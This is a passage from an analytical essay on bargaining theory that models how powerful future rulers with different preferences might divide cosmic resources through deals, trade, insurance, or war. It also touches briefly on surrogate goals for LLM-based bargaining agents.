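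The desire for certainty could use up resources even without an enemy. Gans repeats Bostrom's argument about an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be completely sure it has counted correctly, so it might keep devoting resources to checking. A ruler who wanted to live for a billion years might similarly keep adding backups, shields and telescopes. But Gans's AI has no other use for its resources. A person would probably stop once the remaining danger was too small to be worth the trouble.

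### Opposed interests and actual fighting

Even completely opposed interests don't have to lead to war. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, explains that war is usually a failure to bargain. If two states agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning, they can divide the disputed resources in that proportion and avoid the destruction of war. Rational states may still fight if they can't show each other how strong or determined they are, or if the stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later. Similarly, two individual rulers with linear preferences could settle peacefully while each still wanted everything the other had.

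Force can affect such a settlement without anyone using it. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) extends the jungle model to two people who can trade after one has coerced the other. It treats coercion as a threat that the stronger person makes to get better terms, and concludes that trade rarely begins with that person holding what they would most like to seize. Whether a ruler would do better to carry out the threat or accept a share depends on their preferences, the odds of winning and the losses from fighting. Two saturating rulers, with almost nothing to gain from each other's galaxies, might still go to war if each expected the other to strike first.

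## When would rulers fight for everything rather than accept a share?

A ruler has reason to fight if a chance of winning everything is worth more to them than any share the others would give them. The smallest share they would accept depends on their preferences, their odds of winning and how much a fight would destroy.

### How the odds change a deal

At even odds, Forethought's contest between two logarithmic powers, in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser 1, leaves a surplus of 9,800. More generally, a power that wins with probability p will accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4p) units, and its rival any amount above 10^(4(1 − p)), so:

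Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

The surplus shrinks as the odds become more unequal. It is 6,016 units if one side has a 90% chance of winning, 3,689 at 95% and 879 at 99%. At 99%, the favourite would accept no less than about 91% of everything, while the other side would accept a single unit. Some deal is possible unless one side is certain to win, but both sides prefer an even split to a fight only if the weaker side has at least about an 8% chance of winning.

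These figures also depend on how much the loser keeps. If the winner would take 9,000 units and leave the loser 1,000, then at even odds each side would accept no less than 3,000, and the surplus would fall to 4,000. A deal is less valuable in this case because losing is less frightening. A larger prize has the opposite effect on logarithmic rulers. A ruler with a 99% chance of winning all of R, and otherwise nothing, would accept a guaranteed 81% of R instead.

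### Other preferences, same contest

Forethought calculated these surpluses only for two powers with logarithmic utility. The other columns below are new calculations that use Forethought's numbers and change only the utility function.

| First ruler's chance of winning | Surplus if both are logarithmic | First linear, second logarithmic | First logarithmic, second linear | Both linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
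| 50% | 9,800 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 0 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 997 | 5,018 | 0 |
| 95% | 3,689 | 498 | 3,189 | 0 |
| 99% | 879 | 99 | 779 | 0 |

Two linear rulers' minimum demands add up to 10,001 units, whatever their odds of winning a fight. Forethought's deal divides only 10,000 units, whereas a fight leaves the winner with 10,000 and the loser with 1. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) reaches the same result with two groups, one that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with staples. If the paperclip group is twice as powerful, both groups are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third and a fight in which those are their chances of winning everything.

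A single logarithmic ruler is enough to create a large surplus. At even odds, the linear ruler would accept no less than about 5,000 units and the logarithmic ruler no less than 100, leaving a surplus of 4,900. Tomasik compares this to insurance, where the company can absorb a loss that would ruin its customer, so both gain when the customer pays the company to take the risk. Here the logarithmic ruler gives up resources to avoid the risk of losing. The linear ruler would get between 50% and 99% of the total, depending on how the two bargain. The surplus peaks at about 6,500 units when the logarithmic ruler has a 76% chance of winning, because the linear ruler then asks for less and the logarithmic ruler still fears losing.

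Rulers whose preferences saturate would accept a tiny share of R rather than fight for all of it. A ruler with an even chance of winning all of R would accept a guaranteed 0.69 k instead, and one with a 99.9999% chance would accept 13.8 k.

Weak linear preferences make a big difference, though. The ruler described earlier, whose second purpose has a weight of only a millionth, would hold out for 49.95% of R if it had an even chance of winning all of it. Two such rulers with different second purposes would have a surplus of just 0.1% of R.

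### The cost of fighting

So far we have assumed that fighting destroys nothing. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives an example in which two states bargain over $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100, so fighting is worth $30 to each of them. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each at least $31. In general, suppose that state A wins with probability p and that war costs states A and B c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize. If both are risk-neutral, which is Fearon's term for having linear preferences, they prefer any peaceful deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B to war.

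The same reasoning applies to two linear rulers if war destroys a fraction d of the total, R. The winner would get (1 − d)R, so a ruler with probability p of winning would accept no less than p(1 − d)R, and the other would accept no less than (1 − p)(1 − d)R. These minimum shares add up to (1 − d)R, which leaves a surplus of dR. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, the rulers together have a fifth of everything to gain by avoiding it, whether they are evenly matched or one is almost sure to win.

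Destruction hardly matters for logarithmic rulers, because they dislike the risk of war so much that they already have a strong reason to settle. If war destroyed half of the winner's 10,000 units, each side's minimum demand at even odds would fall only from 100 units to 71. Fearon also points out that the costs in the model are relative to what each state could gain. Two states with little to gain from defeating each other therefore have high costs in this sense, even if the war would do little damage, and two saturating rulers are an extreme case.

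A few people may like risk more than linear rulers do. Tomasik imagines someone who believes that a brain's value grows with the square of its size. They would value a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe twice as much as a guaranteed half, and would refuse any guaranteed share below 71%. Two people with such preferences could agree on a split only if war would destroy at least 29% of the total. Tomasik thinks such people are rare, but physics might make linear rulers favor risk too. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* mentions black holes as a case where value could grow faster than resources. The entropy, or disorder, that a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass, so doubling the mass would more than double its capacity to absorb waste from computing.

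Even these rulers could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots for everything. According to Fearon, Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without going to war. The rulers would need some assurance that the loser would accept the result.

### When both sides expect to win

These calculations assume that the rulers agree on the odds. If both of Fearon's states were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, so no split of $100 could satisfy both. A much smaller disagreement can prevent a deal between linear rulers.

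If two linear rulers each think they have a 55% chance of winning, their demands add up to 110% of what would survive a war, so a deal is possible only if war would destroy at least 9.1% of the total. The next table repeats this calculation for other levels of confidence and gives the surplus for two logarithmic rulers in Forethought's contest, where war destroys nothing.

| Chance of winning that each ruler expects | Destruction required for two linear rulers to have a deal | Surplus for two logarithmic rulers, out of 10,000 |
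|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 9,800 |
| 55% | 9.1% | 9,683 |
| 60% | 16.7% | 9,498 |
| 75% | 33.3% | 8,000 |
| 90% | 44.4% | 2,038 |

Two logarithmic rulers could therefore still settle if each were 90% sure of victory. Two saturating rulers could settle if each were 99.9999% sure.

Small errors add up in a larger group. If five evenly matched linear rulers each believed they had a 25% chance of winning, instead of 20%, they could agree on a deal only if fighting destroyed at least 20% of the total. Five logarithmic rulers with the same beliefs would each accept 10 of Forethought's 10,000 units.

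Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds, so any lasting disagreement must come from information that only one side has. They could share it, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so neither can take the other's word. This problem could be severe for rulers who rely on secret AI systems that nobody has used in a war. Rulers may also not be fully rational, and someone who reached the top by winning a series of risky bets may well overestimate their chances in the next one. Pessimism would make agreement easier. If two linear rulers each expected only a 45% chance of winning, they would have a surplus of 10% of the total to divide even if war destroyed nothing.

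### How much would a conflict waste?

Between two linear rulers who agree on the odds, the gain from a deal depends entirely on d. The losing side in a war could choose to destroy a large amount of resources. Sandberg (2018) notes in *Space races* that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could use up a star system instead of surrendering it. An attacker who wanted only resources would then have used some up and gained none. If both rulers could do this everywhere, d could be close to 1, and even two linear rulers would have nearly everything to gain from a settlement. But a losing ruler might prefer to surrender in return for a small share, and a rival who expected this would not believe a threat to destroy the resources.

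Rulers could also waste resources without attacking each other, by racing to claim empty space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who travel from star to star, build up resources at each stop and launch more probes. Nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed systems, so the first to arrive gets them. After many generations, the settlers at the frontier are descended from those who put the most resources into moving on quickly. Each colony at the very front launches many probes, but on average only one survives to found another colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

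The model doesn't specify what fraction of all resources such a fire would burn. The trunks stand for resources that take a long time to exploit, which might include most starlight, so a wildfire could pass through a galaxy and leave much of the galaxy's energy unused. Hanson also assumes that settlers' values vary and that selection has a long time to act on them, which may not be true of a few rulers who send out probes with fixed instructions. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how our descendants treat the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

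A ruler who wants to use resources for something other than expansion can also expand as fast as a rival who cares only about speed. The ruler's probes can race at full speed until the last reachable galaxies have owners, and then turn to the ruler's real purpose. The extra instructions would weigh almost nothing. If they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after a journey of ten billion years. The race would also end eventually, because the expansion of the universe limits which galaxies can be reached, and burning a galaxy for fuel is pointless once there is nothing left to claim.

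In a standard economic model of contests, each side's share of the prize equals its share of total spending. Two evenly matched linear rulers would each spend a quarter of the prize's value, wasting half of it in total. But rulers can spend only what they already hold, so two rulers with a single solar system between them could not begin by wasting half of 20 billion galaxies. To waste that much, they would have to turn each region into fuel as they settled it, and the extra fuel would have to keep giving them an advantage.

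Sandberg's calculations suggest that using more energy would soon add little to a probe's speed. With perfect engines, turning half of the available mass into energy could launch the other half at 87% of light speed. Turning 90% into energy would raise the speed to 99.5%, but leave only a tenth of the mass to launch. At about 99.7%, collisions with interstellar gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron, although a long, thin probe could go faster. One solar system could supply enough energy for a launch at 87% of light speed. Even the highest speed Sandberg considers would take only about 100 million times as much, which would require roughly a thousandth of the Milky Way.

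Sandberg concludes that powering a fast expansion would use a very small part of the resources it could reach, but allows for exceptions. A dangerous route might require huge numbers of spare probes. Rivals whose probes had reached the speed limit might also send more and more of them to improve their chances of winning. Resources may also be worth far more if their owner saves them until the universe is colder, when computing takes less energy. Sandberg cites an estimate that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. If that is right, a conflict that pushed rulers into using everything early could waste almost all of that value, even if the fighting destroyed no stars.

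So d could be almost anything between nearly 0 and nearly 1. A tiny value makes a deal between linear rulers harder to reach. If an uncontrolled race wasted one billionth of R, avoiding it would save the equivalent of 20 galaxies, but that surplus would disappear if the rulers' estimates of their own chances added up to more than 100.0000001%.

### Why logarithmic rulers should settle early

Forethought proves that, under its assumptions, delaying a deal reduces the expected surplus, whatever the starting odds. The weaker side in a contest might still be tempted to wait in the hope that its odds will improve.

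The proof combines two facts. First, rational people can't expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction. If both sides expected tomorrow's news to raise one side's chance from 80% to 90%, they would already have raised it. The average of tomorrow's possible estimates must therefore equal today's estimate, a property that mathematicians call being a martingale. Second, the surplus is a concave function of p, meaning that its curve always bends downwards. Its second derivative is negative at every value of p:

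S''(p) = −16 (ln 10)² (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p)))

A move towards even odds adds less to the surplus than an equal move away from them removes. By Jensen's inequality, news about the odds therefore can't raise the surplus on average.

For example, suppose one side has an 80% chance of winning, and by next year this chance will be either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus is about 8,409 units today. Next year it will be 9,353 or 6,016, which average 7,685.

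The favourite may still want to wait. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, the favourite would get 5,789 units in a deal today. Waiting would give it either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 6,091. But the weaker side values its prospects next year at only 3,759 units. These two values add up to 9,850, so both sides could do better by dividing the 10,000 units today, with slightly more than 6,091 for the favourite and slightly more than 3,759 for the weaker side. The weaker side would be accepting less than it would get from an equal split of the surplus so that the favourite agrees not to wait.

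This argument fails for two linear rulers. Their surplus is dR at any odds, so news about who is winning doesn't change it. If d is zero, there is no surplus. The argument holds if only one ruler is logarithmic. At even odds their surplus is 4,900 units, but if news moves the odds to 90% for one ruler or the other, the average surplus falls to 3,008.

Linear rulers would have a reason to make a deal early if d, the share of resources a war destroys, depended on the odds. A war between equals might destroy 20% of R, while a ruler with an overwhelming lead might take over without destroying anything. The surplus from a deal would then shrink from 20% of R to nothing as one side pulled ahead. Overconfidence creates a reason to wait. Two linear rulers who each expect a 55% chance of winning may have no deal they would both accept today, but could reach one after seeing evidence that corrects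 them. Forethought's proof leaves out overconfidence because both sides in the model always agree on the odds.

Rulers may also regret early deals. Forethought points out that someone might sign away future resources because they see no use for them, and later discover many. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold them for very little. A ruler who believes their wants are modest could similarly accept a few k when they could have held out for nearly half of R, and regret it if they later found that they had even a weak linear preference.

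### Can patient rulers afford long talks?

Bostrom calculated that 10^13 potential human lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, or 10^29 if people could live as computer simulations. But because galaxies last for billions of years, he concluded that for utilitarians, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk that humanity never settles them would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a linear ruler who wanted as many lives as possible might still have time to negotiate.

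The loss is a tiny fraction of the total. Christiano (2013), in another essay called *Astronomical waste*, reasoned from the universe's age of about 10 billion years that its accessible value probably falls by no more than about one part in 10 billion per year. Ord's figures for galaxies crossing the horizon give about twice that rate. In the running example, rulers who negotiated for a century would therefore lose 10 to 20 k, enough to satisfy a saturating ruler but a negligible fraction of what a linear ruler wants.

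Suppose that war would destroy 10% of R, and that longer talks would make war one percentage point less likely. The talks would save 0.1% of R on average, which at Christiano's rate is worth a delay of 10 million years. Better technology could also make up for some of the delay. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it increases speed by one part in a billion.

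These figures apply only to a ruler who values resources in the far future as much as resources now. If a ruler discounted the future by 1% a year, getting everything a century later would be worth only 37% as much to them as getting it now. An ageing ruler who wanted to enjoy the resources in person might not be able to wait even that long. Bostrom similarly argues that people who care only about those already alive have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that everyone dies of old age first.

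Rulers also can't put off the talks until they have spread out, and the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. Tomasik estimates that if delegates from across the Virgo Supercluster met at its centre and then reported home, one round of talks would take 110 million years, even if every message travelled at light speed.

The balance of power on Earth may force rulers to reach a deal long before the loss of distant galaxies would. Sandberg finds that if two groups launch at the same time and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can reach every destination first. A small lead in resources could therefore raise a ruler's chance of winning from even to nearly certain within a few years. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power like this can make bargaining break down. Long talks are therefore safe only if the rulers stop racing while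 they talk and each can check that the others have stopped. About 30 galaxies would move out of reach during ten years of talks, but a ruler who fell behind in that time could lose all 20 billion.

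## What could rulers gain by trading with one another?

Two rulers who both want as much as possible can still gain from a swap if they want different things most. This can happen because stars provide energy and planets provide metal, some galaxies are near and others far away, and some resources are available now and others only later. If every galaxy were equally useful, two linear rulers would gain nothing by trading, because any unit one gave up would be worth exactly one unit to the other.

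### Different materials, places and times

Tomasik imagines a contest between a faction that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants to simulate as many happy minds as possible. The first needs planets rich in iron and carbon to make steel, and the second needs stars to power its computers. Since both are risk-neutral, a faction with probability p of winning everything can act as if it already owned a fraction p of every kind of resource. The factions can then trade planets for stars, and both do better than they would by fighting.

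Suppose there are 100 units of starlight and 100 units of metal, and two evenly matched rulers each start with 50 units of both. Ruler A values a unit of starlight at 3 and a unit of metal at 1. Ruler B values a unit of metal at 3 and a unit of starlight at 1.

| | A's holding | A's utility | B's holding | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 starlight, 50 metal | 200 | 50 starlight, 50 metal | 200 |
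| After the exchange | 100 starlight | 300 | 100 metal | 300 |
| Owning everything | 100 starlight, 100 metal | 400 | 100 starlight, 100 metal | 400 |

The exchange raises each ruler from 50% of their maximum utility to 75%. Each ruler's utility is still linear, because doubling all their resources would double it. The more their tastes differ, the more they gain. If A cared only about starlight and B only about metal, trade would double each ruler's utility, from 50% to 100% of the maximum. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) finds the same doubling in a formal model of two bargainers who care about entirely different things.

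Two rulers who prefer the same resource can both gain from trade if they differ in how strongly they prefer it. Suppose A values a unit of starlight at four units of metal, and B values it at two. If A gives B all 50 units of its metal for 16.7 units of starlight, A's utility rises from 250 to 267 and B's from 150 to 167. If both valued a unit of starlight at three units of metal, no swap could help either without hurting the other.

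Trade also makes war less attractive. When all resources are alike, two overconfident linear rulers can settle only if war would be destructive enough. In the example with opposite tastes, each ruler gets 75% of their maximum from the exchange, so they could settle even if war destroyed nothing, unless both were more than 75% sure of winning.

Advanced technology might reduce these gains by making resources easier to convert into one another. If A could turn each unit of metal into half a unit of starlight, each unit of metal would be worth 1.5 to A instead of 1. The same swap would then increase A's utility by a third instead of a half.

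Rulers may also care where their resources are. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that some groups might want star systems with rocky planets they could live on, or might value our own solar system more than distant galaxies, while others would be indifferent. An indifferent linear ruler could give up the solar system for slightly more resources elsewhere.

Differences in patience could allow an even better trade. Suppose that one linear ruler discounts the future by 1% a year and another values every year of the next ten billion equally. If the same amount of energy is available every year, the first 1,000 years contain 99.995% of the total value for the impatient ruler and one ten-millionth of it for the patient one. The impatient ruler could take the energy from the first 1,000 years and the patient ruler all the energy after that, and both would get nearly everything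 they wanted. But the patient ruler would also need some energy early on to launch probes, and would have to trust the impatient ruler, who would control almost everything else for a thousand years.

### Insurance and bets

Rulers can also trade when they don't know how much there will be to divide. For example, nobody may be able to tell whether other civilisations have already settled a distant galaxy. Forethought gives an example in which Annie, who is risk-neutral, insures Bob, whose utility is the logarithm of his resources. The total is equally likely to be 200 units or 20, and each of them will own half. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the total is large, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if it is small.

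| | If the total is 200 | If the total is 20 | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Annie's certainty equivalent is the average of her two possible holdings. Bob's is the square root of the product of his two possible holdings, so he benefits more from raising the lower number than he loses from reducing the higher one. He is better off even though his average holding falls from 55 to 44.

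If the total is small, Annie can give Bob at most her 10 units. In return for all 10, Bob would accept as little as 50 units if the total is large. Annie would then have 150 units if the total is large and nothing if it is small. Her average would be 75 units, the most she could get from any deal Bob would accept.

A saturating ruler would give up much more for insurance. Suppose Bob's saturation scale, k, is one unit. He would gladly trade 89 of his 100 units in the good case for one extra unit in the bad case, because he would then have 11 units either way. The trade would raise Annie's average from 55 to 99 units. One linear ruler among saturating ones could therefore end up with most of a large total by selling insurance, without threatening anyone.

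Two linear rulers can both gain from a bet if resources matter more to one of them in some circumstances, though they have no reason to insure each other, since neither minds risk. In Forethought's example, Ava and Ben will each have 50 units of resources. There is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case Ava thinks each unit could do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. He promises Ava all his resources if the theory is correct, in return for 6 of her units if it is not. Ben's expected utility rises from 50 to 50.4, and Ava's from 545 to about 1,040. They would need to agree on who decides whether the theory is correct, and Forethought suggests an AI system that both of them trust.

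Ava can only roughly double her expected utility because Ben has only 50 units to sell. With four partners like Ben, she could buy 200 units at fair odds and multiply her expected utility by about 4.6. In a large market, she could increase it about ninefold. The limit would be tenfold even if the theory made resources infinitely more valuable to her, because her bet has a one in ten chance of winning. In a small group, the number of rulers would limit the gains before the odds did.

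### Goods that serve two outlooks

Rulers may also disagree about what resources are for. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Because their donations would cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. This can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Rebecca would then see the two campaign donations as worth a net $500 to her side, so she should agree if she values a dollar to Oxfam more than 25 cents to her campaign.

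Two rulers who planned to use galaxies to undo each other's work could make the same kind of deal, as long as there is something else they both value.

A single use of resources can sometimes serve both sides. Forethought calls this a hybrid good and gives the example of one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. They might create a society of people who are both very happy and very wise. If this society were 90% as good as each group's own ideal, two equally powerful groups would each get 90% of their maximum, instead of the 50% they would get by dividing the resources equally. Both groups would gain from any society more than half as good as each of their ideals.

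A hybrid good can also give one side leverage. Tomasik returns to the rivals who want paperclips and staples, where the paperclip side is twice as powerful and would normally get two thirds of the resources. If someone designs a staple with room for paperclips inside, the staple side can offer to include them in return for a larger share. If every unit of resources spent on staples also produced half a unit's worth of paperclips, the staple side could take 40% of the resources instead of a third, and the paperclip side would get the equivalent of 80% instead of two thirds.

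In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that linear rulers would find many goods that are nearly ideal for more than one of them. Someone who wants the most value from every unit of matter probably has a very specific use in mind, and that use is unlikely to be nearly ideal for someone with a different goal. Two people could both want as much happiness as possible and still disagree about which experiences are best, or what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. A small change to the design might then lose most of the value for one of them.

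Rivals with similar values may have less to trade than rivals with very different ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, and a third who mostly cares about the environment. Either worshipper could probably make a better deal with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no single act of worship serves both gods. So rulers with the same background and broadly the same ideology would not necessarily find it easier to share the universe.

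Even a perfect hybrid good could only double what two equally powerful linear rulers get, because each would already have half of the maximum without trading. Forethought's essay on moral public goods points out that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems, which probably doesn't exist.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Moral public goods, which many people want to exist for moral reasons, can produce much larger gains because nobody has to value them highly. The million galaxy owners described earlier could all become a thousand times better off this way, but a handful of rulers might never fund such a good.

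Suppose that N rulers have equal shares of R, and that each values a unit spent on their private purpose r times as much as a unit spent on the shared good. Without an agreement, each spends R/N on their private purpose, for a utility of R/N. With an agreement, they spend all of R on the shared good, and each values the result at R/r. The agreement therefore multiplies everyone's utility by:

(R/r) ÷ (R/N) = N/r

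If N rulers with equal resources each value private spending r times as much as spending on a shared good, an agreement to fund the shared good benefits them only if N is greater than r. The agreement makes each ruler N/r times better off. If r were less than 1, each ruler would fund the shared good without an agreement, so an agreement can never make them more than N times better off.

| Value of the shared good, relative to private use | 2 rulers | 3 rulers | 5 rulers | 1,000,000 people |
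|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 4.5 times | 900,000 times |
| 50% | no change | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 500,000 times |
| 25% | a loss of half | a loss of a quarter | 1.25 times | 250,000 times |
| 0.1% | a loss of 99.8% | a loss of 99.7% | a loss of 99.5% | 1,000 times |

Three rulers gain from trade only if they value the shared good more than a third as much as their private purposes, and they come close to tripling their utility only if they value it nearly as much. Most people's concern for strangers is probably much weaker than that. Forethought considers it quite plausible that people value their private purposes a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, in which case at least that many people would have to share power to gain from trade.

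Unequal holdings don't change the condition, because the rulers can all contribute the same amount and keep the rest. Rulers who value the shared good differently can all gain if their valuations, as percentages of the value of private use, add up to more than 100%. Three rulers who valued it at 60%, 30% and 20% could contribute in those proportions, and each would get back 10% more value than they put in.

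Forethought works through a larger example with ten billion people and $100 trillion. For each person, the value of spending on personal needs levels off, while the value of spending on simulations of themselves or on the shared good grows linearly. Each person values the shared good five billion times less than the simulations. If they share the money equally and cooperate, they spend $99 trillion on the shared good. If one person controls all the money, that person spends $400 on personal needs and the rest on simulations. Five rulers with the same preferences would spend $2,000 in total on personal needs and nothing on the shared good, even if they cooperated perfectly.

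The result is different if rulers' private wants run out. Five rulers who each needed only 13.8 k for themselves would use 69 k in total, and if they all wanted the same shared good, they would spend the rest of R on it without any agreement. A small group would fund more of the shared good than a large one, because it would have fewer private wants to satisfy first. Forethought also considers people who always devote a fixed percentage of their wealth to shared goods, which is roughly how people treat charity today. Neither cooperation nor sharing power more widely would make them contribute more.

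The members of a small group can, however, more easily stop each other from free-riding. Everyone would like the others to contribute to the shared good while they keep their own resources. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs could solve this. If each person has a 99% chance of signing, such a contract succeeds 97% of the time among three people, but only about 0.004% of the time among a thousand. A contract that requires fewer signatures can survive a few refusals, but it gives people a reason to let others contribute instead. Forethought calculates that if a thousand people valued the shared good at 1% of private use, a contract that needed 90% of them to sign would succeed only about a third of the time, although it would make them all much better off. So a few rulers could probably enforce such a deal, but it would rarely be worth making.

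Even a lone ruler might fund the shared good if they accepted evidential cooperation in large worlds, an unusual and controversial view of decision-making. On this view, the universe probably contains many people who think alike but can never communicate, and one person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. A ruler who funded the shared good could then expect many distant rulers to be doing the same. But a ruler who rejected this reasoning would keep everything for private use.

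### Threats

A ruler who knows what another ruler values can make threats as well as offers. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. The victim either gives up resources or sees the animals suffer, and is worse off either way than if the other person had never existed.

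Such a threat can be hard to tell from an honest trade. Ord notes that someone who sees no moral value in animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. To avoid paying for nothing, a buyer has to know what the seller would have done without the deal, and even the seller may not be sure. Ord doubts that this problem would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers if the offers did more harm than good. But refusing to pay is difficult if the other ruler might carry out the threat on the scale of a galaxy.

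Threats that rulers carry out can cancel the gains from trade, even if the threats use few resources. In the starlight and metal example, trade raised each ruler from 50% to 75% of their maximum. If a unit of resources could do 25 times as much harm as good in a ruler's eyes, threats that used 1% of all resources would cancel that ruler's entire gain.

The rulers most exposed to threats are those who care more about preventing bad things than about creating good ones, including some who would otherwise be easy to satisfy. Suppose a saturating ruler can get at most 1 unit of utility from good things, but loses 0.632 for every k of resources a rival uses to cause suffering, as much as the ruler's own first k added. A rival who used 1,000 k, a millionth of R, would reduce the ruler's utility by 632. The ruler would give up almost everything they had to prevent this. A linear ruler who had half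 of R and saw good and bad as equally important would lose only 1,000 of their 500,000,000 units of utility to the same attack. Someone who cared only about their own comfort would be safe as long as nobody could reach them or their possessions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. The rulers could agree to ban threats, but those who expected to profit from threats might refuse.

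One proposed defence is to redirect threats toward actions that wouldn't harm the target. Suppose an AI agent bargains for a business owner, and a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business. The owner can instruct the agent to care just as much about preventing the rival from burning $100. The rival can then make an equally effective threat to burn the money, and if the agent refuses to give in, the owner suffers no harm. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would treat the two kinds of threat alike in 101 scenarios. Simply telling a model to do so worked poorly. It worked much better to have the model first translate a threat to burn money into the ordinary threat, and then respond to the translation without seeing the original.

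Rulers who bargained through AI agents could use the same method, so that a rival would threaten to waste some of its own fuel instead of threatening to torture anyone. The method would not stop extortion, because the agent would give in as often as before. The rival would also have to believe that the agent cared about the fuel. An agent's owner might be able to prove this by letting the rival inspect the agent, but a ruler who bargained in person could not offer that proof.

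## How do formal bargaining rules split the total?

When a deal would leave a surplus, many divisions are better for every ruler than a fight. Economists have proposed formal rules for choosing one of them. The rules take as inputs how much each party values every possible outcome and what each would get without a deal. Their inventors were thinking of traders, employers and unions, or pairs of states, so applying them to rulers who divide a universe is an inference.

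In the running example, two rulers divide R, a billion k. Suppose at first that both get nothing if they fail to agree.

### The Nash solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people could expect from a negotiation if they bargained equally well and knew each other's preferences. He set out four conditions for the answer. No other deal should be better for both people, and two people in identical positions should gain equally. If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they should also choose it from any shorter list that includes it. The units used to measure each person's utility should make no difference, since they are arbitrary. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point.

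To prove this, we rescale both utilities so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first deal could produce a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the best equal deal gives each person a gain of 1. Two people in identical positions would choose that deal from the larger set, so they should also choose it from the available deals.

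For two linear rulers, the product is x(R − x), where x is the first ruler's amount in units of k. It is largest when each gets half. If the first ruler is saturating and the second linear, the product is:

(1 − e^(−x))(R − x)

Setting its derivative to zero gives e^x = R + 1 − x, so x is very close to the natural logarithm of a billion, about 20.7. The saturating ruler gets 20.7 k, roughly a fifty-millionth of the total, and falls only a billionth short of their ceiling. The linear ruler gets everything else.

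If the first ruler is logarithmic, the product is ln(1 + x)(R − x), which is largest when:

(R − x)/(1 + x) = ln(1 + x)

The solution is about 53 million k, or 5.3% of R. A larger total would reduce this share. If R were 10^20 k, the logarithmic ruler would get 2.3% of it, and the saturating ruler would get 46 k.

The same rule works for larger groups by multiplying everyone's gains together. With three saturating rulers and two linear ones, each saturating ruler would get 20 k and each linear ruler almost half of R.

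### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Nash's condition about shorter lists is controversial because it makes each person's best possible outcome irrelevant. For example, one ruler might value every unit equally up to half of R and have no use for more. Against a linear ruler, the Nash solution gives this ruler half, the same as if they had wanted everything.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced the condition about shorter lists. They required instead that a person not end up worse off when their options improve at every level of utility the other person might demand. The resulting rule gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain that person could get. The ruler who wants only half of R now receives a third of R, which is two thirds of what they want, and the linear ruler receives the remaining two thirds of R.

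For a saturating ruler against a linear one, the two fractions are equal when:

1 − e^(−x) = 1 − x/R

This simplifies to x e^x = R, so x is about 17.8. For a logarithmic ruler against a linear one, the condition is:

ln(1 + x)/ln(1 + R) = 1 − x/R

The logarithmic ruler then gets 10.8% of R, and both rulers reach 89% of their maximum utility.

| First and second ruler | First ruler's amount, Nash | Share of maximum utility, Nash | First ruler's amount, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Share of maximum utility, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
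|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | half of R | 50% and 50% | half of R | 50% and 50% |
| Logarithmic and linear | 5.3% of R | 86% and 95% | 10.8% of R | 89% and 89% |
| Saturating and linear | 20.7 k | nearly 100% for both | 17.8 k | nearly 100% for both |
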